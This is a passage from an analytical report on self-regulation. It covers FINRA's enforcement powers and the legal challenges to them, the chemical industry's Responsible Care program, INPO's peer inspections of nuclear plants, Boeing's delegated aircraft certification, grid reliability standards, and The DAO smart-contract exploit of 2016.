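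The government replied that the SEC could suspend an expulsion while it considered the appeal, but the judges were not persuaded. The firm had to ask for a suspension and show a strong likelihood of winning. The SEC had once granted Alpine a temporary suspension in two business days, but it had taken two weeks to decide another firm's request and three months to refuse an individual's. Suspending a penalty also does not decide whether the penalty was right.

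The court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had run out. It let the proceeding continue. It also did not block FINRA's lesser penalties, because FINRA can return a fine, withdraw a censure or lift an order if the penalty turns out to be wrong. The ruling was preliminary, and the judges expressly left open whether Alpine had done what FINRA alleged.

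Compulsory membership makes expulsion both effective and constitutionally suspect. The New York traders of 1791 could shut someone out on the spot because they were only refusing to deal with that person. Firms fear expulsion from FINRA because federal law turns it into a ban, and a government agency has to take responsibility for such a ban. Any scheme that uses the state's power to close a business will probably need the same kind of government review.

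The review leaves customers exposed for longer. The judges answered that the SEC could sue Alpine itself and that the public could look up the firm's record on BrokerCheck, FINRA's free online database. BrokerCheck seems a weak safeguard, because customers who hadn't noticed a charge of $5,000 a month probably wouldn't look up the firm's record either.

Waiting for an appeal to finish can be expensive. According to FINRA, Alpine collected its $4 million in the roughly 13 months after the panel's order, or about $300,000 a month. At that rate, it would collect more than $7 million during a two-year appeal.

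The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's case on 2 June 2025. Carlton Fields' *FINRA Raises Curtain on Limits to Membership Expulsion and Denial* reports that FINRA filed a new rule the same day, so that no expulsion would take effect before the SEC could review it. FindKnowDo's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Challenge to FINRA Powers* reports that FINRA promised to ask the SEC for quick decisions and to restrict what a firm could do in the meantime. Restrictions should help with most firms, but they are less reassuring when a firm has already ignored an order. The SEC has since applied the new approach to a crowdfunding website. FindKnowDo's *SEC Stays FINRA Expulsions of Crowdfunding Portal Member* reports that nobody opposed the website's request for a delay.

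Meanwhile, FINRA's appeal committee decided Alpine's original case in March 2025, in *Department of Enforcement vs. Alpine Securities Corporation* (2025). It upheld the expulsion but cut the repayment to $802,678.77, according to AltsWire's *Alpine Securities Expelled by FINRA Amid Federal Court Fight Over Regulator's Constitutionality*. That July, almost six years after FINRA brought the charges, Alpine Securities (2025) filed its brief asking the SEC to overturn the decision.

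FINRA accuses Alpine of stealing a total of more than $54 million from clients, which Alpine denies, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Supreme Court Rebuffs Challenge to FINRA's Authority* (2025). The final repayment order is less than 2 percent of that sum. If FINRA's figure is roughly right, almost all of the deterrence had to come from expulsion, the penalty that takes longest to impose. The SEC's direct approach was not clearly more effective. Its $12 million penalty was about fifteen times as large as FINRA's repayment order, yet FINRA found that the firm went on to mistreat customers.

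### Neither too private nor too public

Some of FINRA's opponents argue that it is really part of the government. Its senior officials would then fall under the Appointments Clause, which requires the president, or someone whom Congress has authorized, to appoint officers who exercise significant federal power. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, written for the Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group, Morgan (2026) argues that the people who run FINRA's examinations and write its rules should be properly appointed officers because FINRA enforces federal law.

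Others accept that FINRA is private and argue that it therefore has too much power. Judge Justin Walker, who partly dissented in Alpine's case, would have stopped the whole expedited proceeding. He argued that FINRA breaches the nondelegation doctrine whenever it enforces federal law, or rules that have the force of law, without first getting the SEC's approval. The majority answered that the charges against Alpine concerned only FINRA's own rules, and that brokers' associations were holding hearings and fining members long before Congress became involved.

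FINRA's defense depends on arguing both that it is private, so the Appointments Clause does not apply, and that it is subordinate to the SEC, so it has no independent government power. In Smith's case, it told the court that it acts "subordinately" to the SEC, and Smith dropped two constitutional claims in response.

The strategy has mostly worked. In April 2026, Judge Beryl Howell of the federal district court in Washington dismissed Alpine's lawsuit. She ruled for FINRA on seven of eight counts, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. She found that FINRA is a private organization that answers to the SEC at every step. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reports that she held the remaining count, about jury trials, belonged in an appeals court. Alpine plans to appeal, according to Financial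 Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*.

Shumaker's *FINRA Under Fire* (2026) describes another pending challenge, a suit in Delaware by two brokerages and a former chief executive. They argue that FINRA's public complaint alone can cut a firm off from the market before any SEC review. The objection has some force, because a bank or client may drop a brokerage on news of serious charges, and a later ruling cannot fully repair that damage.

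The case of Frank Black, a North Carolina broker, shows what can go wrong for the accused. FINRA fined Black and Black's firm almost $250,000 and banned Black from the industry for life over what Black's lawyers call a minor recordkeeping violation. By their account in Pacific Legal Foundation's *Court agrees FINRA is unconstitutional but dismisses case on timing*, the SEC took 11 years to reduce the fine to $73,500 and lift the ban, and did so two months after Black sued. The lawyers are not neutral, but the court's decision in *Frank Black v. SEC* (2026) also dates the proceedings back more than a decade.

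The SEC's review therefore significantly changed the outcome, but far too slowly to be much use to someone whose livelihood depends on it. The case also shows that FINRA can be too harsh, particularly with small firms that have little influence over it, as well as too lenient, which is the usual fear about private enforcers. The SEC needs enough staff to correct either mistake promptly.

### What the enforcement figures can tell us

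FINRA's own figures show how it uses its powers.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New disciplinary actions | 808 | 782 | 743 | 610 | 730 |
| Fines and disgorgement ($ million) | 60.7 | 97.9 | 64.4 | 103.2 | 75.6 |
| Restitution to customers ($ million) | 25.2 | 47.0 | 26.2 | 7.5 | 24.0 |
| Firms expelled | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Individuals barred | 246 | 269 | 227 | 178 | 182 |
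| Individuals suspended | 375 | 386 | 328 | 257 | 354 |

Disgorgement means handing over the profits of a violation. Over the five years, FINRA barred 1,102 people and expelled 19 firms, or about 58 people for each firm. It can remove a dishonest broker without closing the brokerage, which spares customers and colleagues who did nothing wrong. When it does expel a firm, it may also bar the people who ran it. For example, it expelled the New York brokerage Reid & Rudiger and barred its cofounders, according to FINRA's *News Releases & Statements*. Penalties on individuals work best in an industry with many licensed people, each of whom can be replaced.

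Fines and disgorgement averaged about $109,000 per disciplinary action, which would hurt a small brokerage but matter little to a large bank. The average covers a wide range of cases, from minor rule violations to a few very large ones, such as a recent $20 million fine against UBS for failures in its anti-money-laundering controls. Still, by Becker's formula, a $109,000 penalty can deter only breaches that would bring in less than that.

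The law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down 22 percent from 552 in 2024, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). Its 2024 total is lower than FINRA's 730, so the two series can't be combined. Fines rose from $59 million to $75 million even though cases fell. Fines, restitution and disgorgement together rose 77 percent to $154 million.

Restitution to customers, however, fell to about $15 million, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*, and the number of fines of $1 million or more dropped from 15 to 10.

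Brian Rubin, one of the lawyers who made the count, offered several reasons for the fall in cases, according to Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose*. He said a strong stock market tends to produce fewer complaints and violations, there are fewer brokerages to police, and FINRA seems to prefer fixing less serious problems to punishing them.

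All of this is plausible, but fewer complaints can't explain the earlier decline in disciplinary actions. Between 2020 and 2024, complaints made directly to FINRA more than doubled, from 5,472 to 11,908, while new disciplinary actions fell by about 10 percent. Many complaints may have been groundless or about matters outside FINRA's control. FINRA also warns that its figures leave out the many investigations it settles informally or closes without action.

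A falling number of cases could mean that brokers are behaving better or that FINRA is looking less hard. Núñez's model of self-regulation centers on the same ambiguity. Counting punishments can't show which explanation is right, because the count leaves out every breach that FINRA missed. The size of the fines can't either, since one large case can double a year's total. An outsider would need a measure of misconduct that doesn't depend on FINRA's decisions about whom to charge.

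An outside review of FINRA's enforcement program, completed in June 2026, recommended changes to its governance, transparency, consistency and efficiency, according to Morgan Lewis' *Securities Enforcement Roundup June 2026* (2026). These changes mainly concern how FINRA handles the cases it brings, and would make it fairer to members but not necessarily better at catching fraud.

### A deputy with its own payroll

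FINRA comes closest to replacing the government in daily inspection. It monitors trading, examines firms, reviews their advertisements and prepares disciplinary cases, and the industry pays for all of it. If FINRA closed, the SEC would have to hire a large staff with money from Congress or leave much of this work undone.

FINRA substitutes for the SEC much less in making rules and imposing penalties. FINRA drafts rules, but the SEC decides whether to approve them. The SEC can change a punishment FINRA chooses, must have the chance to review an expulsion before it takes effect, and has to go to court if an offender won't pay. The SEC also still brings its own cases, so FINRA's members know it can act without FINRA. In June 2026 it fined a large brokerage $1.9 million for misreporting trading data, and it had penalized Alpine before FINRA did.

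FINRA is also accountable to the public through the SEC, but this arrangement has recently changed. The president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, as Thomas points out, but can't remove FINRA's governors. FINRA's board gives it some protection from a White House that wants to punish or favor particular firms. That protection is limited, because a politically controlled SEC could still reject FINRA's rules, overturn its penalties, or leave appeals undecided.

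Without the SEC, FINRA would still have its examiners, computers and hearing panels, but it could no longer make binding rules, collect fines from offenders who refused to pay or lawfully close a firm. Its larger members could therefore ignore it, much as the restaurant owner can ignore a private laboratory. Congress has repeatedly used FINRA and the NASD to avoid building a bigger agency, but it has not tried to do without one since 1938.

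## Self-policing in chemicals, nuclear power and aircraft certification

FINRA mostly polices misconduct that hurts the offending firm's own customers. In industries that handle dangerous materials or machines, one company's accident can also hurt its competitors, because the public tends to blame the whole industry. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and American chemical companies that had nothing to do with it lost public trust. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) reports that the share of people with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The industry's polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another.

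Nuclear power suffered even more. The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania kept the American industry from expanding for more than three decades, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied other hazardous industries after the 2010 spill. "The industry knows we sink or swim together," one executive said in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

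Shared blame gives companies a reason to police each other, although each would still prefer to leave the work to the others. King and Lenox point out another weakness. The chemical companies were protecting a reputation, and a trade association can do that by improving its publicity instead of its members' conduct. Fishermen, by contrast, run out of fish if they don't restrain themselves.

### Chemicals: a code without inspectors

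The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted the Responsible Care program in 1989. A few sulfuric acid producers had formed the association in 1872 to protect themselves from harmful regulation. By the late 1990s it had about 180 members, which made most of the industry's output. Every member had to adopt the program's ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices.

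The codes covered companies' practices rather than their results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste but set no amount. King and Lenox note that a company could comply by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices.

Each year, members assessed their own compliance and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so. A board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish each other for breaking a collective agreement. The government could enforce ordinary pollution law against any chemical company, but it had no role in enforcing the codes.

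The government, however, required larger plants to report their toxic emissions each year, whether or not their owners belonged to the program. King and Lenox used these reports to compare members with non-members across 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below that level.

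The companies that joined tended to be larger and better known than the rest, and dirtier than others in the same line of business. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members. Total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so the association could truthfully report progress even though its members lagged behind.

King and Lenox's study is better evidence that the program did not help than that it did harm. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. Members' worse performance was also no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, though that test depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990 and could easily miss a real effect.

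Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, accounted more directly for companies choosing whether to join. If companies with stubborn pollution problems join to get help, a simple comparison of members and non-members will make the program look worse than it is. They therefore looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being measured.

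An earlier version, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of a company that local pressure forces to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs the company less, so it is more likely to join. The pressure in New Jersey does not directly affect the company's plant in Louisiana. If Louisiana plants with owners in this position pollute more than similar plants, the program is a likely cause. The method would fail if the company used what it learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant, but the error would make the program look better than it was.

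The published study covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so membership cancelled almost four years of progress. King and Lenox suggest this could happen because membership makes careless companies look like careful ones, and a company under less outside pressure may put less effort into controlling pollution.

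*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), by the same two economists, found a much better result for accidents. Membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. A different statistical method gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. It makes sense that a voluntary program would do more about accidents than about pollution, because an explosion can destroy the company's own property, kill its workers and get on the news, while routine emissions mostly harm other people and attract little attention.

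### What outside certification changed

As legal requirements grew, the share of Responsible Care that went beyond them fell from 87 percent in 1988 to 25 percent in 2002, according to Quality Digest. Outside groups had little confidence in the program and wanted independent oversight. The association made certification by outside auditors compulsory from 2005.

Two studies found no clear benefit from third-party certification, which seems an obvious remedy for the weaknesses of self-assessment. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with non-members before and after the change to certification, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary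 self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison across 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents. Both studies could have missed small benefits, particularly the one on accidents, which are rare.

The likely explanation is that the auditors certified a company's system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, while the program still set no limit on emissions. A company could therefore pass an honest audit and pollute as much as before. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King lists impartial evaluation and pressure from government or activists as features of effective programs. Responsible Care added impartial evaluation without much of that pressure.

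The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, is more positive about the program. In 2024 it reported that participating companies were three times safer for workers than the chemical industry as a whole. That may be accurate, but large companies with professional safety departments might have had a better record anyway.

### Nuclear power: inspection by rivals

Before the accident at Three Mile Island, each utility ran its nuclear plants with little interest in how the others ran theirs. A presidential commission on the accident recommended strict government standards and also told the industry to set and police "its own standards of excellence". Two months later, in December 1979, utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

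INPO writes the standards with help from the industry and checks that plants meet them. The standards go beyond what the law requires. When the oil spill commission studied it, INPO sent a team of about 20 people to each plant every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities just for that inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where they watched operators handle simulated emergencies, then a week or two writing the report. INPO paid salaries comparable with the industry's, so it avoided the shortage of expertise that often affects government inspectors.

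INPO gives each plant a grade from 1 to 5. About 40 percent of plants received a 1, the best grade, and another 40 to 50 percent received a 2. A 5 meant problems serious enough to trigger a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 nuclear utilities in a private room and told them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants that received a 1, an honor that one former executive compared to an Academy Award. The pressure works partly because the other executives know how to run a nuclear plant, so they are less likely than a politician to accept excuses. They also have reason to care, since another meltdown would threaten their own plants.

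Plants with good grades also pay less for insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an industry mutual that covers damage to plants and losses from interrupted power. The insurer can base its prices on INPO's evaluation reports because members have authorized it to see them, according to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. INPO membership is voluntary in law, but the insurer's rules make it very hard to give up. A utility that left would have to tell the insurer and show that it had arranged equivalent oversight. None had ever tried, and the oil spill commission reported that the insurer's board would quickly consider cancelling a departing utility's cover.

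### Peach Bottom and the regulator behind INPO

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses nuclear plants, writes binding rules, inspects plants itself, and can shut them down or fine their owners. Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is the best test of what the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) adds to this oversight.

From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious safety problems there, including workers asleep on the job. Dissatisfied with the company's response, INPO sent letters, scheduled more inspections and met with company officials. The NRC's violation notices cost the company $485,000 in civil penalties between 1983 and 1987, according to the watchdog group TMIA. That averages less than $100,000 a year, a very small sum for a large utility.

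In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. According to the oil spill commission, INPO's concerns had prompted the order. When Philadelphia Electric submitted a plan for reopening, a panel of industry figures assembled by INPO condemned it. INPO criticized the company's management so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

For more than two years, neither peer pressure nor small fines fixed the problem. The shutdown, which required the NRC's authority, forced the company to act. But the NRC might have accepted new procedures and left the same executives in charge. INPO could say with more credibility than a government agency that the managers themselves were the problem.

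The standard account of INPO is Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which credits INPO with much of the transformation in nuclear safety after Three Mile Island. Rees drew on well over one hundred interviews, which can explain how the system worked but are a poor way to measure its effect. Rees also acknowledged the NRC's part in the transformation. King and Lenox cite his later description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and report that INPO had twice shown the NRC an INPO assessment of a plant.

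Plants did become safer. Automatic emergency shutdowns became much less common, and workers' exposure to radiation fell. But the NRC strengthened its own rules in the same years, and every nuclear utility joined INPO at about the same time. There are no comparable American plants outside INPO, so economists cannot make the comparison they made for chemicals.

Most plausibly, INPO improved how well utilities managed their plants, while the NRC made it risky for them to ignore INPO. Without the NRC, INPO might have resembled Responsible Care, though with much better inspectors. The NRC could still have closed plants if INPO had not existed, but it would have known less about which ones were declining and had less influence over who ran them.

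INPO's grades are confidential, and its members are supposed to keep its documents out of lawsuits. This secrecy encourages frankness but prevents outsiders from checking whether INPO is too generous. The Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial, and has sometimes faulted both INPO and the NRC for weak inspections. The NRC publishes its own ratings, which partly offsets these weaknesses. For 2025 it placed five of the country's 95 reactors in the second of its five categories (Davies 2026, *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance Category*).

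INPO now has about 375 employees, including those on loan, and a budget of about $110 million, or a little over $1 million per reactor. If a member utility refuses to comply, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the utility's chief executive or board. INPO wrote this part of the national report, so the report's praise for INPO's results is not independent evidence.

### Aircraft: employees who work for the company and the state

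In aviation the government sets the standard, and the company's own employees do much of the checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new aircraft design is safe, but it has too few engineers to examine every part, so it has long appointed engineers employed by manufacturers to approve technical data on its behalf. The oil spill commission praised this as a good example of government and industry "sharing" experts. There was some evidence that the arrangement worked. Major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, while flights increased at least tenfold.

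In 2009 the FAA went further and authorized Boeing to run its own certification unit. The unit's members acted for the FAA, but Boeing selected them, paid their salaries and decided their promotions.

Two Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported in September 2020 that Boeing had let MCAS act on data from a single sensor and had not treated the software as critical to safety. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and had judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the agency.

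The committee also published a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the responding employees with FAA authority perceived undue pressure. FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favor, so delegation was not the only problem.

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, and in 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the agency. Most of that was compensation, and the criminal fine was $243.6 million. The FAA could have refused to certify the plane, but it did not because it knew too little about MCAS, and the people best placed to inform it worked for Boeing. In Becker's terms, the sanction was very large but the chance of detection before a crash was low.

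Congress kept delegated certification but tightened its rules in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual members of a manufacturer's certification unit, and managers who interfere with them can face civil penalties. Manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical systems. The FAA must also examine assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of critical features.

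These protections have not eliminated the pressure. An expert panel required by Congress reported in February 2024 that Boeing could still retaliate against members of the unit, for example through their pay. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations. According to the agency, a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the unit to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule, even though the member had found that it did not meet the standards. Later that month, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX and 787 jets, a task the agency had taken back after earlier failures. Even after two crashes, the FAA preferred to keep delegating and supervise more closely rather than do all the work itself.

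### The power grid: a voluntary standard becomes law

American utilities founded the organization now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 1968, after a large blackout. It wrote standards for keeping the grid stable, but compliance was voluntary and NERC could not fine utilities that violated them. On 14 August 2003, another blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators from the two countries found that utilities had violated several of NERC's standards and recommended making the standards binding.

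Congress made the power grid's reliability standards mandatory in 2005. NERC, the industry's standards body, still writes them, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission must approve them. Since June 2007, violations in the United States have been punishable by fines, initially of up to $1 million a day, and the limit has risen with inflation. As with stockbrokers, the government kept private experts writing the rules and added the power to punish. Large blackouts are too rare for a simple count to show how much this helped.

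### Which differences match the results

| Scheme | Who sets the standard | Who checks | What a breach costs | What the state can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Trade association | The company itself | Expulsion, in theory | Enforce pollution law, but not the codes |
| Responsible Care since 2005 | Trade association | Outside auditors | Expulsion, in theory | The same |
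| INPO | INPO, with the industry | INPO staff and employees of other utilities | Bad grades, dearer insurance, pressure on executives | Inspect, fine or close the plant |
| Boeing's certification unit | FAA | Boeing employees acting for the FAA | Fines, lost authority or grounding | Refuse certification or ground the aircraft |
| Power grid since 2007 | NERC, with federal approval | NERC and regional bodies | Fines | Reject standards, investigate and fine |

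INPO and Boeing both relied on inspectors from the industry, but those inspectors had different interests. A utility employee who overlooks a danger at another company's plant exposes their own employer to the consequences of a meltdown there, while a Boeing employee who finds a problem in a Boeing aircraft delays their own employer's sales. Industry expertise therefore seems safer when it comes from a competitor who would share the blame for an accident. Such an arrangement has to protect trade secrets, which is easier among utilities that use similar reactors than among companies that compete on technology.

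The schemes also measured different things. INPO's teams watched people operate a plant, while the chemical auditors looked at management systems.

INPO does not lobby. Slides by James Ellis, who once ran it, list a focus on nuclear safety "and nothing else" among the reasons it works. The chemical association had to both police its members and defend them against regulation. The American Petroleum Institute had the same conflict because it wrote drilling standards and also lobbied for the oil industry. One industry representative told the oil spill commission that the institute's standards had come to express the "lowest common denominator". Weak private standards can also weaken the public regulator. The government had adopted many of the institute's standards as its own regulations, and when BP's well blew out in 2010, there were no meaningful federal rules on testing the cement that was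 supposed to seal it.

Competition may matter as much as any of these factors. When INPO began, regulated utilities rarely competed for customers, so a utility that closed a reactor for repairs did not lose customers to a rival. Boeing, by contrast, was racing Airbus to sell a more efficient jet.

These cases are too few to show which difference was decisive. INPO had fewer members than the chemical program and covered its whole industry. It was also backed by a powerful regulator and an insurer, and its members faced little competition. Any one of these differences could explain much of its success, or it may have needed them all. The cases are also famous, and lesser-known schemes might show a different pattern.

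Changes within a single scheme are more informative because fewer other things differ. Responsible Care moved from self-assessment to outside auditors while its sanctions and its lack of emissions limits stayed the same, and neither pollution nor accidents clearly fell. That is fairly good evidence against relying on an independent auditor alone. It does not show whether the auditors would have succeeded with a stricter standard, a real penalty, or both.

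## The DAO exploit and rules enforced by software

The chemical industry's association could expel a member that ignored its codes, but it never did. Software can apply a rule automatically, so nobody has to decide whether to punish a colleague or a paying member. The best-known attempt to run an organization this way was The DAO, an investment fund that raised about 12 million units of a digital currency in May 2016 and lost almost a third of them to an anonymous attacker in June.

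### Blockchains, smart contracts and "code is law"

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions. Many computers keep copies of it, and their operators accept a new entry only if it follows the rules in the software they all run. The DAO ran on a blockchain called Ethereum, whose currency is ether. In 2016, people and companies called miners used their computers to process Ethereum transactions for a fee and add them to the record in batches called blocks. Nobody could alter an old entry unless most miners cooperated, so users treated the record as permanent.

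A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain and can hold money. For example, a tenant could pay a deposit into a smart contract that returns it on a fixed date unless the tenant and the landlord both sign an instruction to do something else. Neither has to trust the other with the money, and the tenant doesn't need a court to get it back.

The slogan "code is law" comes from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. *Now the Code Runs Itself* (Reijers, Wuisman and colleagues, 2018) recounts his observation that regulation in the physical world relies on people's cooperation, whereas software can enforce its control directly. For example, a driver willing to risk a fine can exceed a legal speed limit, but not a limit built into the engine.

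Many blockchain enthusiasts turned this observation into the moral principle that anything the code allows is legitimate and nobody should interfere afterwards. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), a paper on democracy in such organizations, describes a further step from "code is law" to "law is code", in which software creates the rules as well as enforcing them.

### A fund with no manager

DAO stands for decentralized autonomous organization, a body whose rules are smart contracts and whose members vote on what it does. Slock.it, a small German company, wrote most of the code for the one called The DAO. *Experiments in Algorithmic Governance* (DuPont, 2017) tells its history, partly from the inside, because DuPont had hoped to get The DAO to fund a charity for killer whales.

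The fund opened on 30 April 2016. For 28 days, anyone could send it ether and receive voting tokens in return, at first 100 tokens for each ether. Between 10,000 and 20,000 people sent 11,994,261 ether, about 14 percent of all the ether in existence. DuPont values this at $250 million, while most other accounts give about $150 million, probably because the price of ether was changing quickly.

Under the plan, a company that wanted funding would describe its project, token holders would vote in proportion to their tokens, and the code would pay the winners. Profits would flow back to the fund in the same way. The DAO had no directors or employees. Twelve volunteer "curators", including Ethereum's inventor, Vitalik Buterin, would verify contractors' identities and check that their projects were legal, but would not manage the money.

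The code was therefore meant to do most of a regulator's first three jobs. It contained the rules, rejected any instruction that didn't fit them, and gave no official the discretion to make exceptions. Investors' votes replaced public accountability. Christoph Jentzsch, who led the work at Slock.it, told DuPont that The DAO was like a very large joint bank account and not a security, so its creators saw no need to register the sale with a securities regulator.

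The code did not remove people's own interests. The most popular proposal came from Slock.it, which wanted the fund to pay it to develop internet-connected door locks. Some investors worried that the company had designed the fund mainly to finance its own product. As the fund grew, Slock.it increasingly stressed that it neither owned nor ran The DAO, leaving nobody with a clear duty to act if something went wrong.

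### How the attacker withdrew the same money repeatedly

Several people identified problems before the exploit. In late May, the researchers Dino Mark, Vlad Zamfir and Emin Gün Sirer listed eight weaknesses in the voting rules and called for a moratorium on spending. In early June, programmers identified a different flaw, the "race to empty", which could let someone drain a smart contract. The developers of MakerDAO, a similar but much smaller project, tested the attack, found that it worked and warned The DAO's developers.

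To leave The DAO, an investor had to "split" from it by moving their share into a new fund, known as a child DAO. In simplified form, the program handled a split in this order:

1. Look up how much the investor owns.
2. Send that amount to the new fund.
3. Reduce the investor's recorded balance to zero.

Suppose the investor owns 100 ether. If the DAO's code finishes all three steps, the investor gets 100 ether and can't ask again. But a program can also receive payments on Ethereum, and the attacker's program responded to each payment by requesting another split. The DAO's code had not yet reached the third step, so it still found a balance of 100 ether and sent another 100. Twenty rounds would give the attacker 2,000 ether before the balance fell to zero.

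If the program had reduced the balance before sending the money, the second request would have paid out nothing. The DAO's developers understood this kind of mistake and had already corrected it in a planned update. But the update needed a two-week review, a vote by token holders and the miners' cooperation. These steps protected investors from a developer who might slip in a harmful change, but they also delayed the fix.

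According to DuPont, Slock.it and volunteers searched the existing code for this type of bug and found none. On 12 June, Slock.it's Stephan Tual announced that no funds were at risk, a statement Tual later regretted. The attack began five days later. The code was public and only about 900 lines long, so neither secrecy nor size explains why the reviewers missed the type of bug they were looking for.

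The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $50–55 million at the time, and stopped with most of the fund still in place.

### The 33 days between the theft and the fork

The stolen ether went into a child DAO. On the day of the attack, Buterin (2016) explained in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* that the attacker could not withdraw any of it for about 27 days. The code applied this waiting period to everyone, including the attacker, which gave people time to respond.

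The same rule trapped honest investors. A child DAO had the same code as its parent and therefore the same flaw (Hacking Distributed, *Thoughts on The DAO Hack*, 2016), so the attacker could follow investors into their new funds and steal from them there. Replacing a child's code took at least seven days, and turning its contents back into ordinary ether took another 34.

The first response relied on personal contacts. Within hours, a member of the Ethereum Foundation, the nonprofit that supported the software's development, had gathered key programmers in a private chat channel. The group asked the major exchanges, where people trade ether for ordinary money, to stop trading it. Some refused because a halt might cause panic or expose them to legal trouble, but the major ones eventually agreed. The exchanges acted as gatekeepers, since the attacker would need one to turn the ether into dollars.

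Friendly hackers then used the attacker's method to drain the rest of the fund, originally worth about $100 million, into a separate account for safekeeping. The code processed their withdrawals just as it had processed the attacker's.

Getting the stolen money back required a "fork", a change to the software that miners run. Under a soft fork, miners refuse some transactions that the old rules would have allowed. On 24 June, *DAO Wars* (Szilágyi, 2016) announced a version of the Ethereum software that would let miners freeze The DAO and all its child DAOs. Miners would vote by lowering or keeping the limit on computation in each block. The freeze would take effect if the limit was 4 million units or less at a chosen block, due around 30 June.

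A permanent freeze would have stopped the thief from spending the stolen ether but would not have returned it to investors. They could have recovered about 0.70 ether for each ether invested from the funds the friendly hackers had rescued.

On 28 June, Hacking Distributed (2016) described a serious flaw in the planned soft fork. Ethereum charges for computation, which normally makes it expensive to flood the network with pointless work. Under the soft fork, someone could submit a transaction that ran a long computation and touched the frozen fund only at the end. A miner would have to run the whole computation to discover that the transaction was forbidden, then discard it without collecting a fee. The sender could also offer a high fee to get to the front of the queue, knowing that no miner would collect it.

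Miners also could not reliably screen out such programs, because computer scientists have proved that no general method can determine what every possible program will do without running it. The same day, Lange (2016) confirmed the problem for the Ethereum Foundation in *Security Alert* and suggested that miners vote against the freeze until someone found a better solution.

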